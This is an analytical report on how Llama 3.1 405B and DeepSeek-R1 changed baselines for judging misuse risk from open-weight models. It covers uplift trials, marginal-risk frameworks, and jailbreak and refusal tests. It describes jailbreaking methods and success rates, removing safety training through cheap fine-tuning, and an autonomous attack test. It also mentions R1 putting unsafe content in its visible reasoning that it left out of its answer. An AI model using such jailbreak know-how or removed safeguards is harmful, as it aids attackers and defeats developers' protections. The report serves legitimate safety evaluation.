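# How Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 changed the baseline for judging misuse risk from open-weight AI models

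## What a misuse baseline is, and the two models in question

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be open-weight or closed. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers use their leading models only through servers the companies control, while Meta, DeepSeek and others have published theirs as files. Researchers, governments and the companies disagree about how much open-weight models help people do serious harm, such as mounting cyberattacks or making biological weapons.

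Developers who publish a model's weights often argue that the model adds little danger beyond what people can already obtain. The strength of that argument depends on the baseline, meaning the tools that an evaluator assumes a would-be attacker already has. The baseline could be the internet alone, or the internet plus the open-weight models already in circulation. If those models help attackers at all, a new release looks less dangerous against the second baseline than against the first. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, both matter to the choice between these baselines.

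### Why open weights are different

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Companies often describe a release of weights as "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, treats "open-weight" as the more accurate term for most such releases, because the developers don't release their training code and data. Meta's Llama models are among these releases, and they also carry licence restrictions.

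A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them. A company that sells access to a closed model can suspend a customer, quickly correct the model or withdraw it, but no developer can do these things to copies on other people's machines. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which deters casual users, but Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that anyone with a copy can still share it through peer-to-peer networks. The French company Mistral first released one of its models over such a network. A developer can publish a safer version later, but users don't have to switch to it.

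Most of the safeguards around a closed model also sit outside the weights. The provider filters requests and answers, watches for patterns of abuse and closes accounts. A downloaded model runs without these protections. It keeps only its safety training, which leads it to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo that. One explanation, from earlier research cited in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), is that fine-tuning, a relatively short round of additional training, rarely changes what a model can do. It puts a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and a little more training can bring them back. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the original training data so that the ability never forms. This appears to last better, though a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies.

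Users of closed models can get round refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse, and some providers sell fine-tuning access that customers can use to override safety training. But the provider can notice and respond. Open weights also let one skilled team remove the safeguards and republish the model for people who could not have done the work themselves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore recommends that evaluators judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make of it. It adds that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

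### Uplift

Misuse uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with a stated baseline. Written as a formula, with P for probability:

uplift = P(success with the model and the baseline tools) − P(success with the baseline tools alone)

In an experiment, researchers estimate the second term from a control condition, the group or stage that works with the baseline tools only.

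An example with invented numbers shows how the baseline affects measured uplift. Suppose that 5% of people who attempt some harmful task succeed with the web alone, 9% succeed with the web and the best existing open model, and 11% succeed with the web and a new model. The new model's uplift is 6 percentage points over the web (11 − 5), but only 2 points over the existing open model (11 − 9), assuming the older model is of no further use to someone who has the new one. With either baseline, 11% of people succeed with the new model. The 4-point difference is the older model's uplift over the web, and nobody can recall that model's weights.

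Some researchers measure uplift as a ratio rather than a difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the probability of a successful attack with AI divided by the baseline probability. In the example, that ratio is 2.2 when the baseline is the web and about 1.2 when it is the older open model. The two measures can give very different impressions when success is rare. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% multiplies the probability by five but adds only 0.4 percentage points.

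A stronger baseline makes uplift smaller and therefore harder to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a strict significance level of 0.005 for trials of this kind. At that level, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial needs roughly 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the hypothetical difference between 5% and 11%. It needs about 6,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 9% and 11%. A small trial that uses existing open models as its baseline will therefore often find no clear effect even when one exists.

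Even the internet-only baseline is hard to keep free of AI. In human trials for AI safety, the control group commonly has basic internet access and no AI tools. But search engines now build AI into their results, and participants can use a commercial chatbot at home after a session. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, lists both problems and suggests that researchers might bar the control group from certain search engines or websites. That makes the experiment cleaner but less realistic, because a real attacker faces no such restriction.

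*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* documents several conflicting uses of the word "uplift". The research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, without human participants. Two companies can therefore each report "low uplift" and mean different things. The guidelines propose specifying and justifying the control condition, whether it is no tool, standard practice or an alternative tool. An older open-weight model would be an alternative tool.

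### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing technology allows. Absolute risk is the total risk from misuse of the model, whatever else is available. Uplift is only one factor in each, because both also depend on how many people attempt misuse, how much damage a successful attempt does and what defences are in place.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the most influential method for assessing marginal risk in February 2024. It has six steps, and they worked through it for two kinds of misuse. Their treatment of sexual images made without the subject's consent shows how the steps fit together:

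1. Identify the threat: who would do the harm, with what resources and how. Here the perpetrators are typically individuals or online groups who make images of people they know or of public figures.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. People have long used Photoshop for this purpose, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram produced more than 100,000 such images with older techniques.
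3. Establish the defences that exist without open models, such as takedowns by the platforms where the images circulate.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Open image models let non-experts produce sexual images of a specific person, and real cases had already caused clear harm.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Many of these models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible, but action against models tailored to the purpose is.
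6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk in this case. For the automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk from the models of early 2024 to be low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. They also scored seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. In their view, the studies might be correct but could not on their own show that open models had increased the risk to society.

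Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of and offers no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of a release. It therefore cannot settle whether a developer should publish. The framework also leaves the baseline partly open. Its second and third steps describe a world "absent open foundation models", which would put the invented model's uplift at 6 points, but Kapoor and colleagues also allow comparison with other reference points, including hypothetical ones such as a closed release of the same model.

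A few months later, in July 2024, the US government adopted a narrower test. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, set it out in a report on open weights written under a presidential order. The report defined marginal risks as those that widely available weights add compared with closed models or other technologies. A risk counts only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from non-AI tools such as search engines or from AI models below the report's threshold of size and capability. It must also come from future releases and add to the risk from weights already public.

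That last requirement adds earlier open models to the baseline, which would cut the hypothetical model's uplift from 6 points to 2. NTIA wanted to know what unreleased models would add because restrictions on publishing weights work best on models that are not yet public. It said the comparison mattered most for such restrictions. It also rejected the inference that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model as long as equally unsafe systems exist.

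The example does not cover the comparison with closed models, which depends on how well their safeguards work as well as on their capability scores. Suppose a closed model is as capable as the new open one. The open release adds a great deal to what an attacker can do if the closed model's safeguards hold, but much less if jailbreaks easily defeat them.

Everyone who uses these definitions faces a shortage of evidence. NTIA observed that researchers mostly study models after release, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model's weights might arrive only once the weights are public. Two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones, and Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations fail to compare models systematically with such baselines. The *International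 AI Safety Report 2026* also raises a problem with the whole approach, which is that small additions to risk can accumulate over many releases.

### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model", and the figures in the company's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), largely support the "first frontier-level" part of that description. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta used almost 50 times as much computation to train it as for the largest Llama 2. On MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects, it scored 73.3%, against 74.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 77.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B, another large open-weight model released that summer, scored 62.7%. The gap to the best closed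 model was wider on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Llama scored 51.1% and Claude 59.4%. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, also put the model in the class of GPT-4. Llama 3.1's licence binds users to an acceptable-use policy and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission. It allows developers to use the model's outputs to improve other models, and Mitchell's *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that the previous licence largely forbade this. Meta acknowledged that the average developer would find a model of this size hard to run. Before the release, Meta also ran trials with human participants, which used the internet as their baseline.

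DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT License, a standard software licence with almost no conditions. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them to process each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek (2025) announced performance "on par with OpenAI-o1", the leading closed model of a new type that works through a problem at length before answering. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought R1 was slightly worse than o1 and further behind the more expensive o1 Pro, but he considered it the first serious challenge to o1 and far cheaper. DeepSeek measured R1 at 84.0% on MMLU-Pro, more than ten points above Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B six months earlier, though the two companies may have run the test differently.

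Unlike o1, R1 shows users the full text of its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek produced this behaviour in a precursor, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers and a set format while leaving the reasoning unconstrained. During training, R1-Zero's score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its written reasoning grew steadily longer. Readers can use such text to see where an answer came from, and developers can train other models on the outputs. DeepSeek did this itself, distilling R1 into six smaller models by training them on material R1 had generated. It built these models, which have from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama. By DeepSeek's own tests, the two largest matched o1-mini, the smaller version of OpenAI's model. An engineer quoted by Mowshowitz advised that the 32-billion-parameter version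 would run on a high-end laptop. For these versions, at least, hardware costs were no longer much of an obstacle to researchers or anyone else. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that stronger reasoning could make a jailbroken model's harmful plans more workable.

When R1 appeared, evaluators could compare it with existing open models, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had released V3 the month before and built R1 from V3's base version. Newer models, including open-weight ones such as Z.AI's GLM-5.3, have since far surpassed both Llama 3.1 405B and R1.

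## Human trials behind the release of Llama 3.1 405B

Before releasing Llama 3.1 405B, Meta ran two trials with human participants. In one, employees tried to break into practice computers. In the other, two-person teams wrote plans for fictitious chemical or biological attacks. Meta compared how participants performed with the model and with the internet alone. It reported no significant uplift in either trial and cited both results on the day of the release.

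### Why Meta started from the internet

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an open letter in favour of open-source AI that same day. He argued that because models learn from information already on the internet, people who worry about harm should start by asking whether a model "can facilitate more harm than information that can quickly be retrieved" with a search engine. *Meta unleashes its Llama*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, quoted the passage and presented the argument as sound enough for models that could do little more than repeat their training data. It expressed more doubt about future software that could reason and carry out complex plans.

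A model trained on public text might still help a novice more than the web does, by finding, combining and explaining within minutes material that the novice would need weeks to piece together. Zuckerberg's wording allows for this, since it refers to what people can retrieve quickly. Answering his question takes an experiment with the web as the baseline.

The letter also argued that open models help defenders. Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta protects its social networks by running AI systems at scale, and he expected defenders elsewhere to hold small-scale attackers in check with the same tools. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* that Meta manages this because its tools are better than the attackers', and that a company loses this advantage when it publishes its best models. He added that many kinds of misuse, such as a biological attack, have no defender in a position like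 Meta's on its own networks.

Meta had made a fuller argument in March 2024, in comments to NTIA for its report on open weights. It endorsed the marginal risk analysis of Kapoor and colleagues and named two comparisons to make, with existing technologies and with closed models. Its example for existing technologies was phishing. Meta argued that criminals were phishing long before language models and that the harm comes only when a recipient acts on the message, so countermeasures such as multi-factor authentication matter more than restrictions on models. It said closed models also carry risks from leaks, insiders and fallible safeguards. It mentioned earlier open models mainly to argue against relying on secrecy, since equally capable ones were, it wrote, already generally available.

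The phishing example shows where defences work best, but language models could still increase the risk. A criminal who can write more convincing messages at lower cost will reach more people who act on them, unless the defences are complete.

Meta conceded in the same document that a sophisticated developer might remove a model's safeguards, and that it knew of no technical means of regaining control over public weights that a determined and capable actor could not overcome. It therefore emphasized assessment before release. By this reasoning, much depended on the tests it ran before 23 July 2024. Meta also wrote that red-teamers, the testers who imitate attackers, need the weights to emulate determined adversaries such as states. It did not think every model should be open, and had limited access to a voice-generation model because of the risk of impersonation.

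### The cyberattack trial

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a suite of security tests that Meta published with the model, describes the first trial in detail. Of 141 Meta employees who volunteered, 97 were eligible and 62 completed both stages. The researchers classed 31 of them as experts based on certifications, hacking competitions and professional experience in attacking systems. They classed the other 31 as novices, regardless of their jobs. All participants had to be familiar with the Linux command line, so even the novices were technically literate.

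Each participant spent an hour attacking one computer with a search engine but no language model. After a break of five to ten minutes, they spent an hour attacking a different computer with a search engine and Llama 3.1 405B. Both targets came from Hack The Box, a commercial site for hacking practice. The researchers divided each attack into four phases: finding the services running on the target, identifying a possible weakness, exploiting it to get in, and gaining full administrative control. The model had no connection to the target, so participants copied text between the chatbot and their own terminal. They didn't know which model they were using. They timed themselves, and the study lead then corrected the times using records of their commands.

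| | Novices (31) | Experts (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in phases completed with the model | +22% (32 to 39) | −6% |
| p-value for the difference between stages | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Average time saved on phases completed in both stages | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| Participants who felt they learned faster with the model | 22 | 17 |
| Participants who reported less mental effort with the model | 22 | 13 |

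The novices completed about one phase each in either hour, and none gained full control of a target. A p-value of 0.34 means that, if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. The survey answers were more favourable to the model, at least among novices, but Wan and colleagues found only very weak correlations between how much people felt the model had helped and how much faster they had worked. One expert said the model evaluated possible next steps well but was poor at identifying specific exploits.

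Every participant used the web first and the model second, so any difference between the two hours combines the effect of the model with that of an hour's practice on a similar task. The researchers randomised which computer each person attacked first, so a difference in difficulty between the computers should not have biased the comparison. Randomising the order of the tools as well would have balanced out the effect of practice, though people who began with the model might have used what they learned from it in the web-only hour. Separate groups would have avoided that problem but required more participants.

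Participants would normally do better in the second hour because of practice, so the novices' 22% gain may overstate how much the model helped them. Other aspects of the trial could have hidden a benefit. The second hour came at the end of a session, and people whose session overran may have felt rushed. One participant let the model finish its long answers in case the observers wanted the complete text. Seven of the experts did the second stage on a later day after the model's server failed. The results don't show how far these effects cancelled out. In their appendix, Wan and colleagues write that they cannot attribute the novices' gain to the model, to chance or to bias, but in the main text they are more confident and call the uplift "negligible".

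The size of the trial is a more serious limitation. Wan and colleagues state that it could detect only large effects, because success varied so much from person to person. Their published counts for the novices allow a rough calculation of how large. If each completed phase counts as an independent event, the ratio of phases completed with the model to phases completed without it is:

39 / 32 ≈ 1.22, with a 95% interval of 1.22 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/32 + 1/39)), or about 0.76 to 1.95

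The result is therefore compatible with anything from a 25% fall in the number of phases novices completed to almost a doubling. By the same method, the model would have had to increase that number by about 85% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. These figures are only rough, because one person's phases are not independent of each other. The researchers used a log-rank test, which compares how quickly two groups finish a task and, in its standard form, treats the groups as different people. The same people took part in both stages of this trial, so a test that paired each person's two results would probably have been more sensitive.

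Failing to find uplift doesn't show that it is too small to matter. To show that, researchers usually name in advance the smallest uplift that would be a concern, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. Wan and colleagues name no such figure. The confidence interval for novices has an upper limit near 95%, so that result would fail any strict version of the test. For experts, they give a percentage but no counts, so a confidence interval can't be calculated.

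The setting also limits how far the result applies. Hack The Box users mostly rated the two targets in the three easiest of ten difficulty categories, and Wan and colleagues warn that uplift on harder targets might differ. The targets were still hard enough that novices had plenty of room to improve. Real attackers also have more than an hour, and a model that saves nine minutes on a phase could matter either more or less over several weeks of work.

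### Attacks without a human operator

Meta also tested whether the models could attack a deliberately vulnerable Windows server on their own. The researchers gave each model control of one machine, told it to act as an expert attacker, and supplied a short list of leaked passwords, one of which was valid. In each of 100 rounds, the model issued a command and received the output. The scenario followed the stages of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

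Meta ran this test 20 times with the smaller Llama 3.1 70B and 23 times with the 405B model. Both were good at finding open ports and services, but neither used this information to gain initial access, and all their attempts to exploit weaknesses failed. Meta also ran the test 22 times with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 20 times with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2 72B. None of the four models completed any task that Meta had rated high-risk.

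Wan and colleagues also report that the 405B model and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes succeeded in moving data around the network. This belongs to a later stage of an attack and is hard to reconcile with a complete failure to get in. They used language models to grade the transcripts and acknowledge that one of these models produced false positives, which may explain the discrepancy.

A failure under these conditions is weaker evidence of what a skilled group could achieve. The researchers used a single agent with a plain prompt and did not ask it to plan or check its own work. They acknowledged that attackers might do better by fine-tuning the model or building a better agent around it. They also cited work at Google in which a better agent improved results on Meta's previous test suite by a factor of up to 20. The autonomous test therefore gives only a lower bound on the ability of Llama 3.1 405B,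 which could be much higher with better tools.

### The chemical and biological planning trial

Meta's published account of the second trial is much shorter. The company recruited people with relevant scientific or operational backgrounds and put them in teams of two. Low-skill teams had no formal training, and moderate-skill teams had some training and practical experience. Each team had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack, covering the main stages from obtaining an agent to delivering it. Control teams had only the internet, while the other teams also had a Llama 3 model. Meta doesn't say whether it assigned teams to the two groups at random.

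The teams with a model used a version that could search the web, read documents and run calculations, and that Meta had loaded with hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Any benefit from these tools and papers would also have counted as uplift, so the absence of a detectable difference is somewhat more informative than it would have been with a chatbot alone.

Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then rated the plans at four stages of the attack, on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success. To reduce bias and disagreement among them, Meta used a Delphi process. Experts in such a process typically give separate ratings, see how the others judged, and revise over several rounds. Meta combined the ratings into one score per plan and found no significant difference between teams with a model and teams without one. It also found no significant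 difference when it analysed the 70B and 405B models separately, or the chemical and biological scenarios separately. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks.

Readers cannot check how strongly the data support this conclusion, because Meta did not publish the number of teams, their scores, an effect size or a confidence interval. Meta said that a power analysis in a preliminary study had ensured that the sample was large enough, but it did not say how large an improvement the sample was meant to detect. A sample that would reliably reveal a 50% improvement in scores might miss one of 15%. The separate analyses are weaker evidence than the overall one because each rests on fewer teams.

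Secrecy explains some of the gap. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the scientific assessment cited above, notes that evaluators keep key evidence about biological weapons confidential to prevent misuse. This justifies withholding the plans and perhaps the scoring criteria, but the number of teams or the width of an interval seems unlikely to help an attacker.

Meta's public summary went further than its technical account. In *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), posted on the day of the release, Meta said the aim was to find out whether the model could help malicious actors plan or carry out attacks, compared with using the internet. It wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift". But the participants only wrote plans, so the trials didn't test whether the model helps people carry out attacks. "Meaningful" is also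 a judgement about the size of the uplift, and a test of statistical significance can't show whether an effect is large enough to matter.

A model's effect on planning may overstate or understate its effect on real attacks. A team with an excellent plan may still fail in the laboratory, so even a clear improvement in planning might add little danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded, as Meta had, that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase a person's ability to plan a biological attack beyond what the internet already allowed. It also stressed that access to information is only one part of the chain that leads to harm, and that researchers had not yet shown in detail how better planning raises the risk across the whole chain. But a model might be most useful in the laboratory, where a novice needs to work out why a procedure has failed. Meta's trial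 could not have detected such help, which researchers have tried to measure in later laboratory trials.

Many assessors assume that weapons work requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people acquire only through practice and can't easily put into words. If they are right, a text-based model can do little for a beginner. Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject this assumption in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. They examine cases in which people without formal expertise succeeded at technically difficult tasks, including a Norwegian ultranationalist in 2011, and argue that safety assessments underestimate the risk. They also criticise existing benchmarks for overlooking what a model can do for people who are already skilled. Meta's trial had a similar gap, since it included no highly trained teams. Brent and McKelvey report that Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and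 Claude 3.5 Sonnet could accurately guide users through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and they conclude that existing models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. This challenges Meta's low-risk assessment of Llama 3.1 405B, but it concerns the accuracy of the model's guidance, not how much better people do with the model than with the web alone.

### Which version of the model Meta tested

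Users can strip the safety training from open weights, so evaluators learn little about what an attacker could do with a model from a trial in which it refuses dangerous requests. Three days after the release, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy complained in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) that Meta seemed to have tested only the version with safeguards. It called Meta's work "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system" and said that researchers had stripped the safeguards from a Llama 2 model for $200.

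For the cyberattack trial, the complaint looks mistaken. According to the appendix to *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, participants used an "unmoderated" version of the 405B model. Wan and colleagues don't define the word. It could mean that the model had no safety training, or only that it ran without Llama Guard 3, the separate filter Meta supplies to screen requests and answers. For their phishing test, however, they say they used "helpful-only" models so that safety training would not hide what the models could do. Refusals probably did not hold back the participants in the human trial either.

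The Center for AI Policy had a stronger case on biology. It saw no evidence that Meta had tested whether the model could help with biological weapons with its safeguards removed. Meta lists the tools it added to the model for the planning trial but doesn't say whether the model's safety training was still in place. If the model refused some of the teams' requests, the trial measured the combined effect of the model's knowledge and Meta's safeguards, which an attacker could remove.

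For both trials, Mowshowitz would give a finding of insignificant uplift only partial weight, and only if the testers had a deliberately unsafe version of the model. Ideally, he argued, they should also be able to fine-tune it and build software around it, because attackers will be able to do so for as long as copies exist. The chemical and biological trial partly met this standard, because its model had access to search, documents and code. Neither trial included a version that Meta had fine-tuned to do the harmful task better. Meta told NTIA that testers need the weights to imitate determined attackers, which gives the critics some support on this point.

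Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade said that his team could strip the safety training from the earlier Llama 3 70B within minutes for 50 cents, and he expected the cost for the 405B model to be low as well. He thought that attackers might for the first time prefer an open-weight model to a closed one, because its maker could not shut down a malicious version. Joshua Saxe, who co-wrote *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, replied for Meta that he respected these concerns and that the company had shown its work by publishing its tests and a paper about them. This was a fair reply to a charge of secrecy about the cyber tests, since outsiders could rerun the automated ones, but it didn't answer Ladish's point about fine-tuning, which *CYBERSECEVAL 3* had listed as a subject for future evaluations.

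Mowshowitz, one of the critics, put the chance that the model was safe enough at more than 99% and considered the release good for the world on balance, leaving aside national security. He based his confidence almost entirely on experience with other GPT-4-level models rather than on Meta's trials. He worried that Meta would use similar tests on a much more capable model, miss a real danger, and publish weights that nobody could recall. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* still lists uplift studies among the company's methods, alongside automated tests and red-teaming.

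### Where Meta compared the model with other open models

In both human trials, the control group had access to the internet but not to a language model. This understated what an attacker could use in July 2024, when open-weight models such as Qwen2 72B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B were already available. Meta used these models for comparison only in automated tests.

One of them simulated spear-phishing, in which an attacker tailors a deceptive conversation to a particular victim. Another language model played the victim, and a judge model scored 250 conversations for each system. The judge rated GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2 72B as significantly more successful than Llama 3.1 405B. Four people also rated a sample of ten cases without knowing which model had produced them. Their average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.62 for the 405B model and 1.53 for Mixtral. Wan and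 colleagues concluded that the Llama models were unlikely to pose a greater risk than publicly available alternatives. This is a marginal-risk argument with earlier open models in the baseline, and these scores support it. A criminal who already had Qwen2 would have gained little by switching to the 405B model, although simulated victims may not behave like real ones.

A test of software exploitation had a different result. The models had to find inputs that would break small, artificial programs, and Llama 3.1 405B did better than every other model in the comparison, including Mixtral. It beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22% or 23% (the paper gives both figures). The release therefore added some capability beyond the open models of the time. Wan and colleagues still judged the danger to be small, because they also compared language models with non-AI methods and saw no evidence that any model outperformed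 conventional tools and manual work on software of realistic size.

The web-only baseline in Meta's human trials was stricter than one that included earlier open models, which would only have shrunk any measured uplift. If Llama 3.1 405B gave attackers no uplift over the web, it also gave them none over the web and Qwen2 together, so Meta did not need to argue that similar models were already available. But this reasoning holds only if the true uplift over the web was close to zero, and neither trial established that. A 30% uplift for novice hackers, for example, would be well within the range consistent with the cyber trial's results. To measure how much of that uplift was new, Meta would have needed participants who used an older open model. The chemical and biological trial came closest, since some teams used the 70B model and others the 405B, but Meta compared each group with the web-only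 teams and published no comparison between the two.

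## Refusal and jailbreak tests of DeepSeek-R1

The first widely reported safety tests of DeepSeek-R1 were simpler than Meta's human trials, which measured how much a model helped people. They measured only whether R1 would answer harmful requests. In this kind of test, researchers send a model a list of harmful requests, either in plain words or wrapped in a jailbreak, and count how many it refuses. Because they need no human participants, they can publish results soon after a release. Less than two weeks after R1 came out, one team reported that the model had blocked none of the team's attacks.

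### The Cisco test

Researchers at the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published that result on 31 January 2025. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, a program wrote and revised many jailbreaks. The attack success rate is the percentage of requests for which at least one jailbreak worked, and people checked the successes by hand. Cisco said the whole assessment cost less than $50. The 50 prompts were the harmful requests themselves, not common jailbreaks, as Fortune (2025) described them.

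Cisco's post gives R1's attack success rate as 100% and shows the other models' results in a chart. The same team published a technical paper a few days later. In it, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, give these figures for the version of the attack that they also used on R1:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% |
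| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% |
| o1-preview | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% |

The paper confirms the 96% for Llama 3.1 that Futurism took from Cisco's comparison, and adds that the model ran without Meta's Llama Guard filter. But SecurityWeek, citing Cisco's post, reported 26% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, less than half the paper's figure for o1-preview. In the paper, o1-preview's rate ranges from 6% to 56% depending on the version of the attack, so different methods may explain the gap.

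Some readers reversed the results. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* that GPT-4o had blocked 86% of harmful prompts and Gemini 64%, but those were the shares that got through. GPT-4o blocked 14%, which makes the comparison with R1 much less favorable to OpenAI.

R1 and Llama 3.1 405B differed by two requests out of 50. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time. R1 and GPT-4o differed by seven requests, and a gap that large would occur by chance only once or twice in a hundred tests. The test is therefore evidence that R1 is more vulnerable than the closed models, but it doesn't establish a difference between R1 and Llama 3.1 405B.

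Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, might have compromised R1's safety mechanisms. Comparing finished models can't show that these methods were the cause, and Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly even though Meta had spent heavily on training it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of the model's reasoning, offers the simpler explanation that R1 had not had extensive safety training.

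### Ready-made jailbreaks and plain requests

DeepSeek ran a less demanding test, closer to what an ordinary user might do than a program that tries many jailbreaks on one request. It described the test in a safety report added to a later version of *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on subjects from discrimination to violent crime. GPT-4o judged each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreaks picked at random from a collection of 2,232 and ran the test again.

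| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

R1's result on this test differs greatly from those of the other open-weight models, V3 and Qwen2.5. Since V3 and R1 share a base model, the difference between them must come from later training.

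The filter makes an even larger difference. On DeepSeek's own service, a program checks each user's question for sensitive keywords, and V3 then reviews the flagged conversations and can retract the answer. With the filter, the service refused 87.3% of the jailbroken questions. Downloaded copies lack it, and DeepSeek advises developers who offer R1 to the public to build something similar. The figures for the closed models include the effect of any filters their providers use.

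Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, the highest rate of any model in the comparison. With the filter, the rate was 6.6%. DeepSeek's claim that the model performs "exceptionally well" on these questions therefore fits only the hosted service.

DeepSeek also ran HarmBench without jailbreaks. Without the filter, R1 scored 35% for safety when the judge saw both its reasoning and its final answer, and 58% when the judge saw only the answer. R1 evidently included some unsafe content in its visible reasoning that it left out of its answer. DeepSeek attributed much of the poor score to copyright questions. For example, R1 would supply the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song on request. That explanation doesn't apply to the Cisco test, because Sabbaghi and colleagues sampled from HarmBench's standard requests, which are separate from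 its copyright questions.

Academic comparisons from the same period mostly agree that R1 was less safe than its closed rivals. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested R1 and a beta version of OpenAI's o3-mini on the same unsafe requests, written in styles such as role-play, technical language and misspellings. R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as o3-mini, many of them excessively detailed. Of the OpenAI models the researchers had tested earlier with the same requests, only GPT-3.5 seemed less safe than R1, and they had not checked that comparison by hand. They also didn't know whether the public version of o3-mini would keep the beta's guardrails.

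Researchers disagree about whether R1 is less safe than V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports some evidence that it is substantially less safe, and DeepSeek's own figures also suggest this. But *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), which compared 12 models on 17 categories of risky questions, found that R1 refused about 67% of the questions, some eight percentage points more than V3. The researchers classed none of R1's answers as harmful, including those to questions it didn't refuse. A model can respond to a risky question with a warning or harmless general information, so refusing less often doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous.

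### The US government's evaluation

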